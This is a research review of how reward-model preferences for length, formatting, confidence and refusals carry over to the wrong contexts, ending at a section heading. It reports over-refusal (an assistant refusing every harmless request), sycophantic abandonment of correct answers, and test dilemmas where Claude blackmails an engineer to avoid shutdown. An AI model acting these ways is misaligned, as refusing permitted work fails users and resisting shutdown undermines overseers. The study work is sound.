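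The estimated length correction also performed poorly in their tests. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chat requests, it cut the correlation between reward and length, pooled over answers to all prompts, from an average of 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five ended up favouring longer answers. A reward model can therefore look neutral about length on average while favouring long answers on one kind of prompt and short ones on another, and these preferences may not match people's.

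Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained policy but did not report what happened to the other features. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) extended the work on length to formatting, with evidence that reward models can favour lists, bold text and exclamation marks. Lists may suit a recipe but not a letter of condolence, so, as with length, a general preference doesn't show whether reward models favour them on prompts where they are wrong.

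Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, looked for cases where people preferred the shorter answer. From 140,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, they kept English exchanges with a single request, no code and a clear winner. They then selected 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the human votes only 20% to 51% of the time, and 33% on average.

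Most of these models score below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they lean towards the longer, more formatted answer where people chose the other one. But selecting pairs by their votes also selects for careless or unusual votes. In the running example, a reward model with exactly the right rule would agree with people on only 69% of the pairs in which they chose the shorter answer. Long answers are also often better in other ways, so even a reward model that did not use length might score below 50% on this test. An average of 33% probably reflects a real bias, but a smaller one than the gap between 33% and 100% suggests.

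Liu and colleagues then edited the reward models to weaken their response to features such as length, formatting and confidence. This raised the average from 33% to 51%. But a rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so the gain doesn't show that the edited models had learned when people want a short answer. The method uses one set of edits for each dataset, so tutorials and quick facts in the same dataset would get the same edits.

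The same paper also reports results by subject for the RM-Bench pairs in which the right answer has the plainer style. Before editing, the five models chose the right answer for 26% of general chat requests, 32% of programming tasks, 41% of mathematics problems and 85% of safety prompts. Style evidently decides the choice more often in some subjects than in others. The models may have learned to discount style in safety prompts, or the difference between a safe and an unsafe answer may be so large that the same bonus for style rarely outweighs it.

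Whether formatting should count also varies, at least in the data developers use for testing. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface features of text as short pieces of code, then tested which features predict the chosen or rejected answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark with several categories of task. They measured each link with an odds ratio. For length, this is the odds that an answer over 300 words was rejected, divided by the same odds for a shorter answer.

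| Category | Feature of the answer | Predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Ties | A bulleted list of fewer than ten words | Chosen | 4.4 |

In the Focus category, 82% of answers over 300 words were rejected, and the odds ratio implies a rejection rate of about 42% for answers of 300 words or fewer. In Factuality, answers with section headers were more likely to be chosen. In the category for precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features predicted the outcome. The strongest links were with refusal wording in the safety category.

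A reward model that applied one rule about structure to all categories would therefore lose accuracy in some of them. But Ravuru and Srivastava analysed only the benchmark's answers and did not test a reward model. The links may come from how the benchmark's makers produced the rejected answers rather than from what people want.

Their other experiments show that models don't always learn the shortcuts available in their training data, so the model itself has to be tested. In a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, they found a word pattern with an odds ratio of 10. When they rewrote sentences to remove it, neither of two trained classifiers changed its predictions significantly, though only 27 rewrites were usable, so they could have missed a small effect. Three other patterns affected one classifier but not the other.

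### Confident wording

Fein and colleagues' test of confident wording comes closest to the standard of evidence. They wrote each answer to a set of factual and reasoning questions in two ways, such as "The answer is 1989" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1989." The direct version is better if the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, but the hedged version is better if the question is when the Soviet Union dissolved, because 1989 is then wrong and the hedged version at least signals doubt. This is a preference reversal pair because the same two answers swap rank when the question changes.

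All five reward models significantly favoured the direct version even when the answer was wrong. Their accuracy at choosing correct answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers included an expression of uncertainty.

One explanation is that the reward models didn't know which answers were right, and so couldn't tell when hedging was appropriate. Fein and colleagues tested this by removing the models' general response to hedging. They averaged the hidden representations of hedged answers and of direct answers, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. From the representation h of every answer, they then subtracted its component along that direction:

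h′ = h − (p · h) p

With a linear head u, this subtracts (u · p)(p · h) from the reward, using the same direction p for every question.

After this change, each reward model favoured direct answers on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. So the models contained some information about when confidence was justified, but a stronger preference for direct wording had outweighed it, as in the mixed model above.

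This is good evidence that a context-free preference can hide a conditional one. It also suggests that the preference for directness is simple enough for one correction to work across many questions. The same approach reduced the length bias but had little success with sycophancy or sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. Those preferences may depend on context in more complicated ways.

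Fein and colleagues set the correct ranking themselves, on the reasonable principle that a wrong answer should at least admit doubt. They did not check whether the annotators behind the five reward models had followed this principle.

### Do the annotators have the same biases?

A developer could reply that annotators like long, tidy and confident answers, so the reward model has learned its data correctly. Bu and colleagues partly agree. They treat some preference for length as a legitimate part of human judgement, and found that removing it made reward models less accurate.

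However, a reward model can match its annotators' choices on average and still mispredict them on particular prompts. The context-free model in the running example correctly predicts the annotators' overall choices but greatly overestimates how often they choose the longer answer to a quick question. To defend the model, the developer would have to show that annotators also favoured long answers to quick questions.

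Bu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and the law. For each topic, they measured how strongly human ratings correlated with answer length. They also measured how much a reward model's accuracy changed when they lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, compared with doing the reverse. People's preference for length varied by topic. The ordinary reward model's response to length was consistently stronger than the corrected models', while the model with a weight computed from the prompt followed the human pattern more closely. But because one measure is a correlation and the other a difference in accuracy, the comparison can't show how far the ordinary model overshot the human preference.

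Chatbot Arena votes can't settle the question either, because the people who voted are generally not the annotators whose judgements trained the five reward models, and the two groups may want different things. A reward model could then score 33% on Liu and colleagues' test and still accurately reflect its own annotators' preferences, though the result would be just as bad for users who want the shorter answer.

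The explanation that reward models learn these biases from annotators works least well for the newer models that marked down long correct answers in mathematics. Their developers had deliberately curated the data against verbosity, so annotators' fondness for length can't be the cause. The explanation is more plausible for confident wording. Annotators often can't check whether an answer is right, and may have chosen the confident version of a wrong answer because it sounded better informed. A reward model that does the same has learned their mistake rather than extended a sound preference too far, so the remedy would be to give annotators a way to check the facts.

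## Do preferences about how to refuse carry over between kinds of request?

Preferences about refusals can carry over to requests where they are wrong, especially when the training data are unbalanced. In the clearest case, a reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, and the assistant trained on it refused every harmless request in a test set.

Whether and how to refuse depends on the request. The table shows three examples from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024).

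| Request | Right reply |
|---|---|
| "give me a malware program in C++" | A brief apology and a plain refusal |
| "I've been so sad lately, I want to end it all" | A caring reply that acknowledges the person's distress and gives no methods |
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | A full answer, since a process is just a running program |

An assistant that refuses the Python question is over-refusing, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines as rejecting benign prompts because they superficially resemble harmful ones.

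Refusals are a cleaner test of how preferences generalize than length is. The sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" makes sense after any prompt, so a researcher can change the prompt and still know how the reply should rank. It should score above working malware, but below a caring reply to a suicidal person or an answer to a question about Python.

### Writing the conditions down

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote these conditions down as explicit rules. Their policy sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. The categories depend on what the user wants, so two requests on the same subject can need different replies. Under the policy, the model should comply when a user asks for a story whose main character commits suicide, but give a soft refusal when a user says they want to die.

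One reason for the rules was that annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help a user in another country.

The rules use propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it criticizes the user. When a request calls for a hard refusal, the ideal reply refuses without criticizing the user, a judgemental refusal is less good, and a reply that complies is unacceptable. When a request calls for compliance, refusing is unacceptable. The proposition that a reply refuses therefore counts in the reply's favor for the malware request and against it for the Python question.

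A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues combine these estimates with the score r from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each φ is a probability, either that a proposition is true or that the reply belongs to a class such as "ideal". To set the weights w, they generate better and worse replies to each prompt and minimize

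max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to a reply that does what the user asked and 1 point to a refusal, and the weight on "ideal" is 4. If the language model assigns a 90% probability to a refusal being ideal for the malware request, the refusal gets 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6 points, and the reply that provides the malware stays at 3. For the Python question, if the language model assigns the same probability to the answer being ideal, the answer gets 3 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.6 points and the refusal stays at 1.

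The method still requires a correct label for the type of response each prompt calls for. If the label is wrong, the rules reward the wrong kind of reply. Human labellers agreed with 96% of the automatic labels for soft refusals, 90% for hard refusals and 85% for compliance.

### How a reward model learned to tolerate needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared their rules with ordinary RLHF, which used annotators' ratings. The annotators knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for months, but the first assistant trained on their ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

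The researchers traced the problem to the mix of comparisons. The training set had equal numbers of prompts that called for a hard refusal and prompts that called for an answer, but only a third of the latter came with a refusal rated as bad. Good refusals therefore outnumbered bad ones by three to one.

In a toy version, a reward model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart can only give refusals a fixed bonus, whatever the prompt. If refusals win three out of four comparisons, the best bonus is log 3, or about 1.10 points. The model then gives a refusal a 75% chance of beating a good answer about Python. With equal numbers of good and bad refusals, the best fixed bonus is zero, and a model can lower its loss only by learning which prompts call for a refusal.

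The real reward model did better than the toy one, but it still gave needless refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only about 1% of its training data. The similar scores are good evidence of spurious transfer, because the annotators' guidelines called for answers to these prompts. But the reward model can't fully explain the assistant's behaviour. With a reward gap near zero, the ideal policy from the first section would refuse harmless prompts no more often than the reference model does. The assistant probably also carried over the habit of refusing from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

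Mu and colleagues corrected the data by putting a refusal among the worse replies to every prompt that called for an answer. The table compares the assistant trained on the corrected data with two others. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the assistants' replies.

| Training signal | Replies free of disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
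| Helpfulness and corrected human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The correction ended the blanket refusals, but the assistant still refused 15% of harmless requests.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusals barely distinguish chosen from rejected answers in HH-RLHF, and concluded that refusal alone does not introduce a strong bias. But the average effect could also be weak because annotators strongly favour refusals of harmful requests and strongly dislike refusals of ordinary ones, and the two preferences cancel out.

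### When annotators dislike refusals

Training data can also teach a reward model to mark down refusals that are justified. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which answer people choose. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, after adjusting for length. The strongest examples were mostly proper refusals of toxic requests, paired with answers that often contained unsafe content. (Annotators for HH-RLHF leaned the other way on violent and illegal requests.)

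Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). Each test item has four replies, one of them correct. The reward model gave the correct reply the highest score in only 8.9% of items, compared with 25% for random guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 training pairs that most strongly showed a dislike of refusals, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the benchmark's other tasks.

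The low score is a serious failure for a model meant to train a safe assistant, but it isn't clearly spurious transfer. Arena voters chose unsafe answers to toxic requests, so the reward model had learned a preference they held for such requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that Arena votes do little to encourage less harmful answers. A developer who wants justified refusals needs different labels, because a reward model that generalized better from the same votes would match the voters' choices more closely.

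### What a high safety score can hide

Leading reward models do far better on the same test. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 96.9% on safety and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.7%. Among LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.9%, Claude Opus 4 89.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.1%.

However, each safety item pairs one reply that doesn't comply with three that do. A reward model that gave any refusal a huge bonus would score 100%, so the test can't detect over-refusal. Ravuru and Srivastava found that refusal wording is the strongest surface predictor in this category, which fits this design.

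The same problem makes it hard to interpret the effect of training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of seven or eight billion parameters, using either of two preference datasets. For every base model, training on the Skywork data gave a safety score 5 to 9 points higher than training on the Tulu data. The Skywork data may have taught the models to recognize harmful requests, or only to score refusals higher.

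The *RMB* benchmark by Zhou and colleagues is harder in one respect, because some of its pairs contain two harmless replies to a harmful request, and the reward model must pick the better one. On the harmlessness pairs, where guessing would score 50%, the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 76% of the time and Tulu-v2.5-13B 55%. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels only 78% of the time, so Skywork's score may be close to the highest meaningful one. But the prompts are all attempts to elicit harmful content, so *RMB* doesn't test for needless refusals either.

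Some developers don't rely on the reward model alone to judge refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies to harmless prompts by averaging the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-mini, an LLM judge instructed to look for refusals. This suggests some distrust of the reward model, though a careful developer might add such a judge even if they trusted it.

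### How people rate different refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested both people and reward models on five kinds of reply:

- Direct refusal: the reply declines without elaboration.
- Refusal with reasons: the reply declines and explains why.
- Redirection: the reply declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance: the reply gives general information and leaves out usable details, without mentioning that it does so.
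- Full compliance: the reply answers the request completely.

The questions sound harmless but could serve a harmful purpose. For example, one asks how companies prevent network intrusions, and the person asking is either an IT specialist protecting an employer or someone planning to break into corporate networks. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question.

In the user study, 480 people in the United States each played the requester in eight exchanges, four with a harmless motive and four with a harmful one. They rated each reply on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how far ratings for each kind of refusal fell below those for full compliance, calculated by summing the study's regression coefficients for each case.

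| Reply | Satisfaction: harmless motive | Satisfaction: harmful motive | Ethical appropriateness: harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness: harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −2.95 | −3.05 | −1.66 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.16 | −2.21 | −1.92 | −0.97 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.47 | −2.02 | −1.41 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.25 | −0.66 | −0.56 |

People preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive, and partial compliance always came second. But a direct refusal lowered perceived appropriateness only about half as much when the motive was harmful.

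Zheng and colleagues interpret their regression differently. They conclude that motive hardly matters on average, and that people with a harmful motive react worse to refusals. They base the second conclusion on the coefficients for combinations of refusal and harmful motive. But the regression also includes a term for whether the reply suited the motive, which the other terms already determine, so only the sums of the coefficients have a clear meaning. Those sums show that people with a harmful motive were less dissatisfied with outright refusals.

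### How reward models rate the same strategies

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models (two Skywork models, two QRM models and Tulu-v2.5-13B) score all five kinds of reply when the input included no motive, a harmless motive or a harmful motive. GPT-4o also scored the replies as an LLM judge, on a scale from −3 to 3.

Adding a harmful motive to the harmless-sounding questions reversed most of the models' preferences, from full and partial compliance to direct refusals and refusals with reasons. This is strong evidence against a single rule about refusing that applies regardless of context. It also agrees with the earlier results on stated criteria, since the motive was stated in the input, though a real attacker would rarely reveal it.

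The new ranking isn't always right. One of the questions, "How do vaccines work?", is paired with the harmful motive of writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work. An accurate explanation would do little to help with that speech, so a model that ranks refusal higher may be responding to the stated motive and not to what the answer could be used for.

The models also disagreed on a second set of 440 requests, which sound harmful but can be harmless in context. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Yet QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.8% on RewardBench 2's safety items, where preferring the refusal counted as correct. One possible explanation is that Zheng and colleagues required fully compliant replies to maintain ethical standards, so those replies may have contained little dangerous content.

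People and reward models differed most over partial compliance. People liked this kind of refusal best, but the reward models often ranked it last among the refusals. However, they ranked it among the best on the harmless-sounding questions when the motive wasn't harmful. Zheng and colleagues argue that reward models undervalue partial compliance and that training should encourage it.

User ratings are an imperfect guide to how an assistant should refuse. Partial compliance is deliberately vague and hides that it is withholding something. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons, so many probably didn't notice the omission. A reward model that gives partial compliance a lower score may reflect a reasonable preference for clear answers and open refusals. Similarly, few developers would want an assistant to decide whether to help someone planning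 a break-in based on how satisfied that person would be.

### Is the caution intended?

A developer might argue that over-refusal is an acceptable result of a sensible default. Suppose that helping with a harmful request is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing is better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 5%. The developer would then want the reward model to favour refusals for many requests that turn out to be harmless.

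This argument applies to ambiguous requests but not to the Python question, which has practically no chance of causing harm. It also fails for Mu and colleagues' first assistant, which refused prompts that it should have answered under their written policy.

Where no such policy exists, a developer could compare the reward gap between a refusal and an answer for "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I stop a Python process?" The risk is the same, so intended caution should not change the gap. If the refusal scores higher relative to the answer when the prompt contains "kill", the reward model has probably learned to react to the word. For ambiguous requests, the developer could ask the original annotators to estimate how likely each one is to be harmful and to choose between a refusal and a good answer. If the model has learned the intended caution, its preference for refusal should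 grow with the estimated risk, and its choices should match the annotators'.

Mu and colleagues' corrected assistant answered 95.5% of the prompts from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but 84.7% of all the harmless requests in the human evaluation. Alarming words therefore seem to be only part of the problem. Many of the harmless requests it still refused were probably closer to the policy's boundaries, where the annotators may have judged the risk differently from the researchers.

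## Does the carry-over reach the assistant trained on the reward?

An assistant can apply a preference to the wrong requests even when developers reward it only where they want it. OpenAI rewarded a playful style under one personality setting, and a habit of mentioning goblins spread to the model's conversations outside that setting. Other training generalizes too little and changes an assistant's behaviour only in situations close to the training examples.

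There are three routes by which a preference can reach the wrong context:

- **Transfer inside the reward model.** The reward favours a feature in contexts where it shouldn't, and the policy learns to produce whatever earns reward. The tests in the earlier sections looked for this.
- **Transfer during policy training.** The reward favours the feature only in the right context, but the updates that make a behaviour more common there also make it more common elsewhere.
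- **Transfer through recycled data.** Developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, which pass on the habit without the context that earned the reward.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a habit spreading beyond its original context comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

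This time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in conversations where the user had selected the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI used that personality's system prompt to instruct the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and the part it quotes doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

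OpenAI then compared answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, some answers contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and others didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. (This is the share of datasets with a positive difference, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was.)

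The reward explained why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned them without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

### How a reward in one context changes another

The ideal policy from the first section would not behave like this. Its formula treats each prompt separately, so if creature words add no reward under ordinary prompts, their probability there stays the same. Real training updates one set of weights that all prompts share, so a change learned on some prompts can affect the others.

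Suppose the log-odds that an answer mentions a goblin are a under ordinary prompts and a + d under the Nerdy prompt. The reward pushes up only the sum a + d, but a gradient step raises a and d equally because the sum depends equally on both. If training raises the log-odds under the Nerdy prompt by 1, it raises them under ordinary prompts by 0.5. For a rare word, mentions become about 2.7 times as common with the Nerdy prompt and 1.6 times as common without it. The nearly equal growth that OpenAI saw would mean that almost all of the change was in a, the part common to all prompts.

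Equal proportional growth also explains how the habit could spread and still look like a Nerdy problem. If 1 in 100 Nerdy answers mentions a goblin, the 78-fold difference implies about 1 in 7,800 elsewhere. Doubling both rates gives 2 in 100 and 1 in 3,900, which keeps the ratio at 78 and is a tiny absolute change outside Nerdy.

A penalty for drifting from the reference model would do little to stop this. The penalty is based on the average of log(π/π₀), and doubling a rate of 1 in 7,800 raises that average by only about 0.00005.

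### How the habit got into later training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a creature word, and the policy then uses the word more often. When developers reuse those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the next model uses the word even more readily.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

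OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for its coding agent, Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

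### Which routes does OpenAI's evidence support?

The evidence best supports transfer during policy training, because mentions rose even without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward. Something else, such as another reward or recycled examples, could have raised mentions both with and without the prompt.

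Transfer through recycled data is plausible but less well supported. The creature words were in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but OpenAI doesn't report how a model behaves without those examples. GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the Nerdy reward before OpenAI removed it, so we can't tell whether its increased use of those words came from the recycled data or the reward.

The case gives no evidence that a reward model carried the preference into other contexts, because this reward scored only Nerdy answers. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on pairwise preferences. Perhaps a reasonable preference for playful language turned into a preference for creatures, but the published figures don't show whether people liked the goblins under the Nerdy prompt.

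Even if a reward model applies a preference only in the right contexts and passes every reversal test in the earlier sections, the assistant trained on it could still apply the preference too widely. Developers therefore have to test the assistant itself, including in contexts where they never applied the reward. We can't tell from one case about a harmless word how often this happens, or whether habits with more serious effects spread as easily.

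### Agreement learned from neutral pairs

A habit that no single training example displays is much harder to find than goblins, which developers can locate with a word search. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe such a habit in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models factual multiple-choice questions and then challenged the answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, so any change of answer was a mistake.

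The open model OLMo-3-7B gave in to 12.5% of challenges before DPO and 31.6% afterwards. In about half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and nobody compared the two. For most of the other half, GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 models. The rest was a small set of multi-turn conversations.

The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer, in percent. Blank and colleagues base their main results on challenges that don't name another answer, but they also tested challenges that name a specific wrong one.

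| Model | Challenge names no answer | Challenge names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B before DPO | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| After the original DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| After DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1 | 97.0 |
| After DPO with Qwen3-32B chosen, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 38.1 | 98.7 |
| After DPO with those labels swapped | 0.6 | 81.7 |
| Tülu-3-8B before DPO | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| After the original DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |
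| After DPO with Qwen3-32B chosen, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 27.0 | 59.7 |

Swapping the labels on the same kind of pairs took OLMo from 38.1% to 0.6%, so the direction of the preference caused the change.

The training pairs did not appear to favor agreement with the user. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A rule favoring agreement would therefore have fit these data poorly.

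### What did the pairs teach?

Blank and colleagues' explanation starts from how the pairs were made. Write p_C(y) for the probability that the chosen model writes answer y, and p_R(y) for the rejected model's probability. If someone shows you two answers, one from each model, the odds that the chosen model wrote y₁ and the rejected model wrote y₂ are

p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / (p_C(y₂) p_R(y₁))

The log of these odds is the gap between two rewards of the form r(y) = log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)). This reward fits the labels best, and it is higher for anything the chosen model does more often than the rejected one, whether or not that improves the answer. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of the challenges that named no answer, and Qwen3-0.6B gave in to 0.6%. A student that learns this difference from ordinary requests may also apply it when a user pushes back. The student can also overshoot, as OLMo did by giving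 in almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B.

Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The OLMo-2 family is a useful check because its smaller model gives in more often. Choosing the smaller model's answers over the larger model's produced a rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for the reverse.

In one pair, however, Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), but choosing its answers still raised OLMo's rate of giving in to 24.5%. So the students may have learned something that usually accompanies giving in, such as doing what the latest message asks, since many of the challenges are instructions like "Correct yourself immediately."

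The right-hand column of the table also suggests that "agreement" may be the wrong name for what transferred, because the students became more likely to abandon an answer when challenged but not generally more likely to adopt the user's. OLMo already accepted nearly every wrong answer that a user named, so its rate could hardly rise. Tülu's rate could have risen, but it fell from 71.4% to 59.7% even as the model became more likely to give in to other challenges.

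The effect isn't specific to DPO. Six other methods that train on chosen and rejected answers gave rates of 32% to 45%, though some of those models often failed to give a readable answer. Training only to imitate the chosen answers gave a rate of 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

Removing the examples responsible also proved difficult. Blank and colleagues ranked pairs by comparing each one's effect on the model's internal representations with the overall change in behaviour. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing up to 60,000 had little effect. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen recipe reached 31.1%, about the same as the full dataset, so many pairs probably each contributed a little.

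These experiments used DPO-style methods, which have no separate reward model, so any transfer in the reward is also transfer in the policy. Training a separate reward model on the same pairs would also push it to learn what distinguishes the two teachers. The experiments did not test whether that model would also favour giving in to a challenge, and they did not cover larger students or other kinds of conversation.

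### When training changes too little

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 used chat without tools, and it didn't carry over well to fictional dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent and can pursue its goal by unethical means. In one dilemma, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

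Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the training examples by their scores from Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, and they think the scores were a poor measure of behaviour in this setting. If they are right, the reward model did not generalize well enough to these dilemmas.

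Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethical obligations cut misbehaviour on the original test to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, so the original test alone would have made the problem look solved.

In a much smaller dataset, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test's, and it did better in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

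Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar but more general problem at Anthropic, where alignment training often generalizes poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward, so they show how behaviour spreads in a policy, not how a reward model generalizes. They do rule out the idea that whatever a model learns in one context will carry over to all the others.

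### What decides between too much transfer and too little?

Part of the difference comes from what developers measure. The 175% rise in goblins made the word 2.75 times as common. If safety training cut the odds of misbehaviour by the same factor, a rate of 22% would fall to about 9%. The first change looks like an uncontrolled habit and the second like failed training, although the two shifts in log-odds are equally large.

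The variety of the training examples probably matters too. The Nerdy reward covered many kinds of task, and the difference between the two Qwen models appeared across tens of thousands of varied requests. A change that helps on all of them is likely to be a general one. The dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues wrote to resemble the test were much more alike, so a model could improve on them by learning how to act in that kind of story. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some chat training made behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster, even though the tools were useless for the task.

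But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the effects of narrow training sometimes spread widely. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how training a model on wrong answers in one area, such as insecure code, can lead to misbehaviour in many others. It attributes this to an internal feature that represents a misaligned "persona", a type of character the model can adopt. If the easiest way to fit the examples is to strengthen a character the model already represents, the model may also adopt the rest of that character's behaviour. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* compares learning to "be misaligned" with learning to be misaligned only on medical questions. The general version is more stable, but the reason is still an open question.

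Training on the advice data may have generalized widely for a similar reason. Explanations of why an action is right apply to more situations than the action does, and they may strengthen a character that behaves well in all of them. But the character can have limits, as when Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

What a model learned earlier also affects how broadly it generalizes from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values their developer intended, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. The same preference data may therefore teach a narrow habit to one model and a general one to another.

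## How can annotation record the context a preference depends on?

The most direct way to record context is to state it before the annotator chooses and store it with the choice. Reasons, ratings and details about the annotator also help, but they leave more of the context to be guessed. Contexts inferred after the choice are the least reliable, because they may describe the winning answer instead of the reason it won.

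### Splitting the error in two

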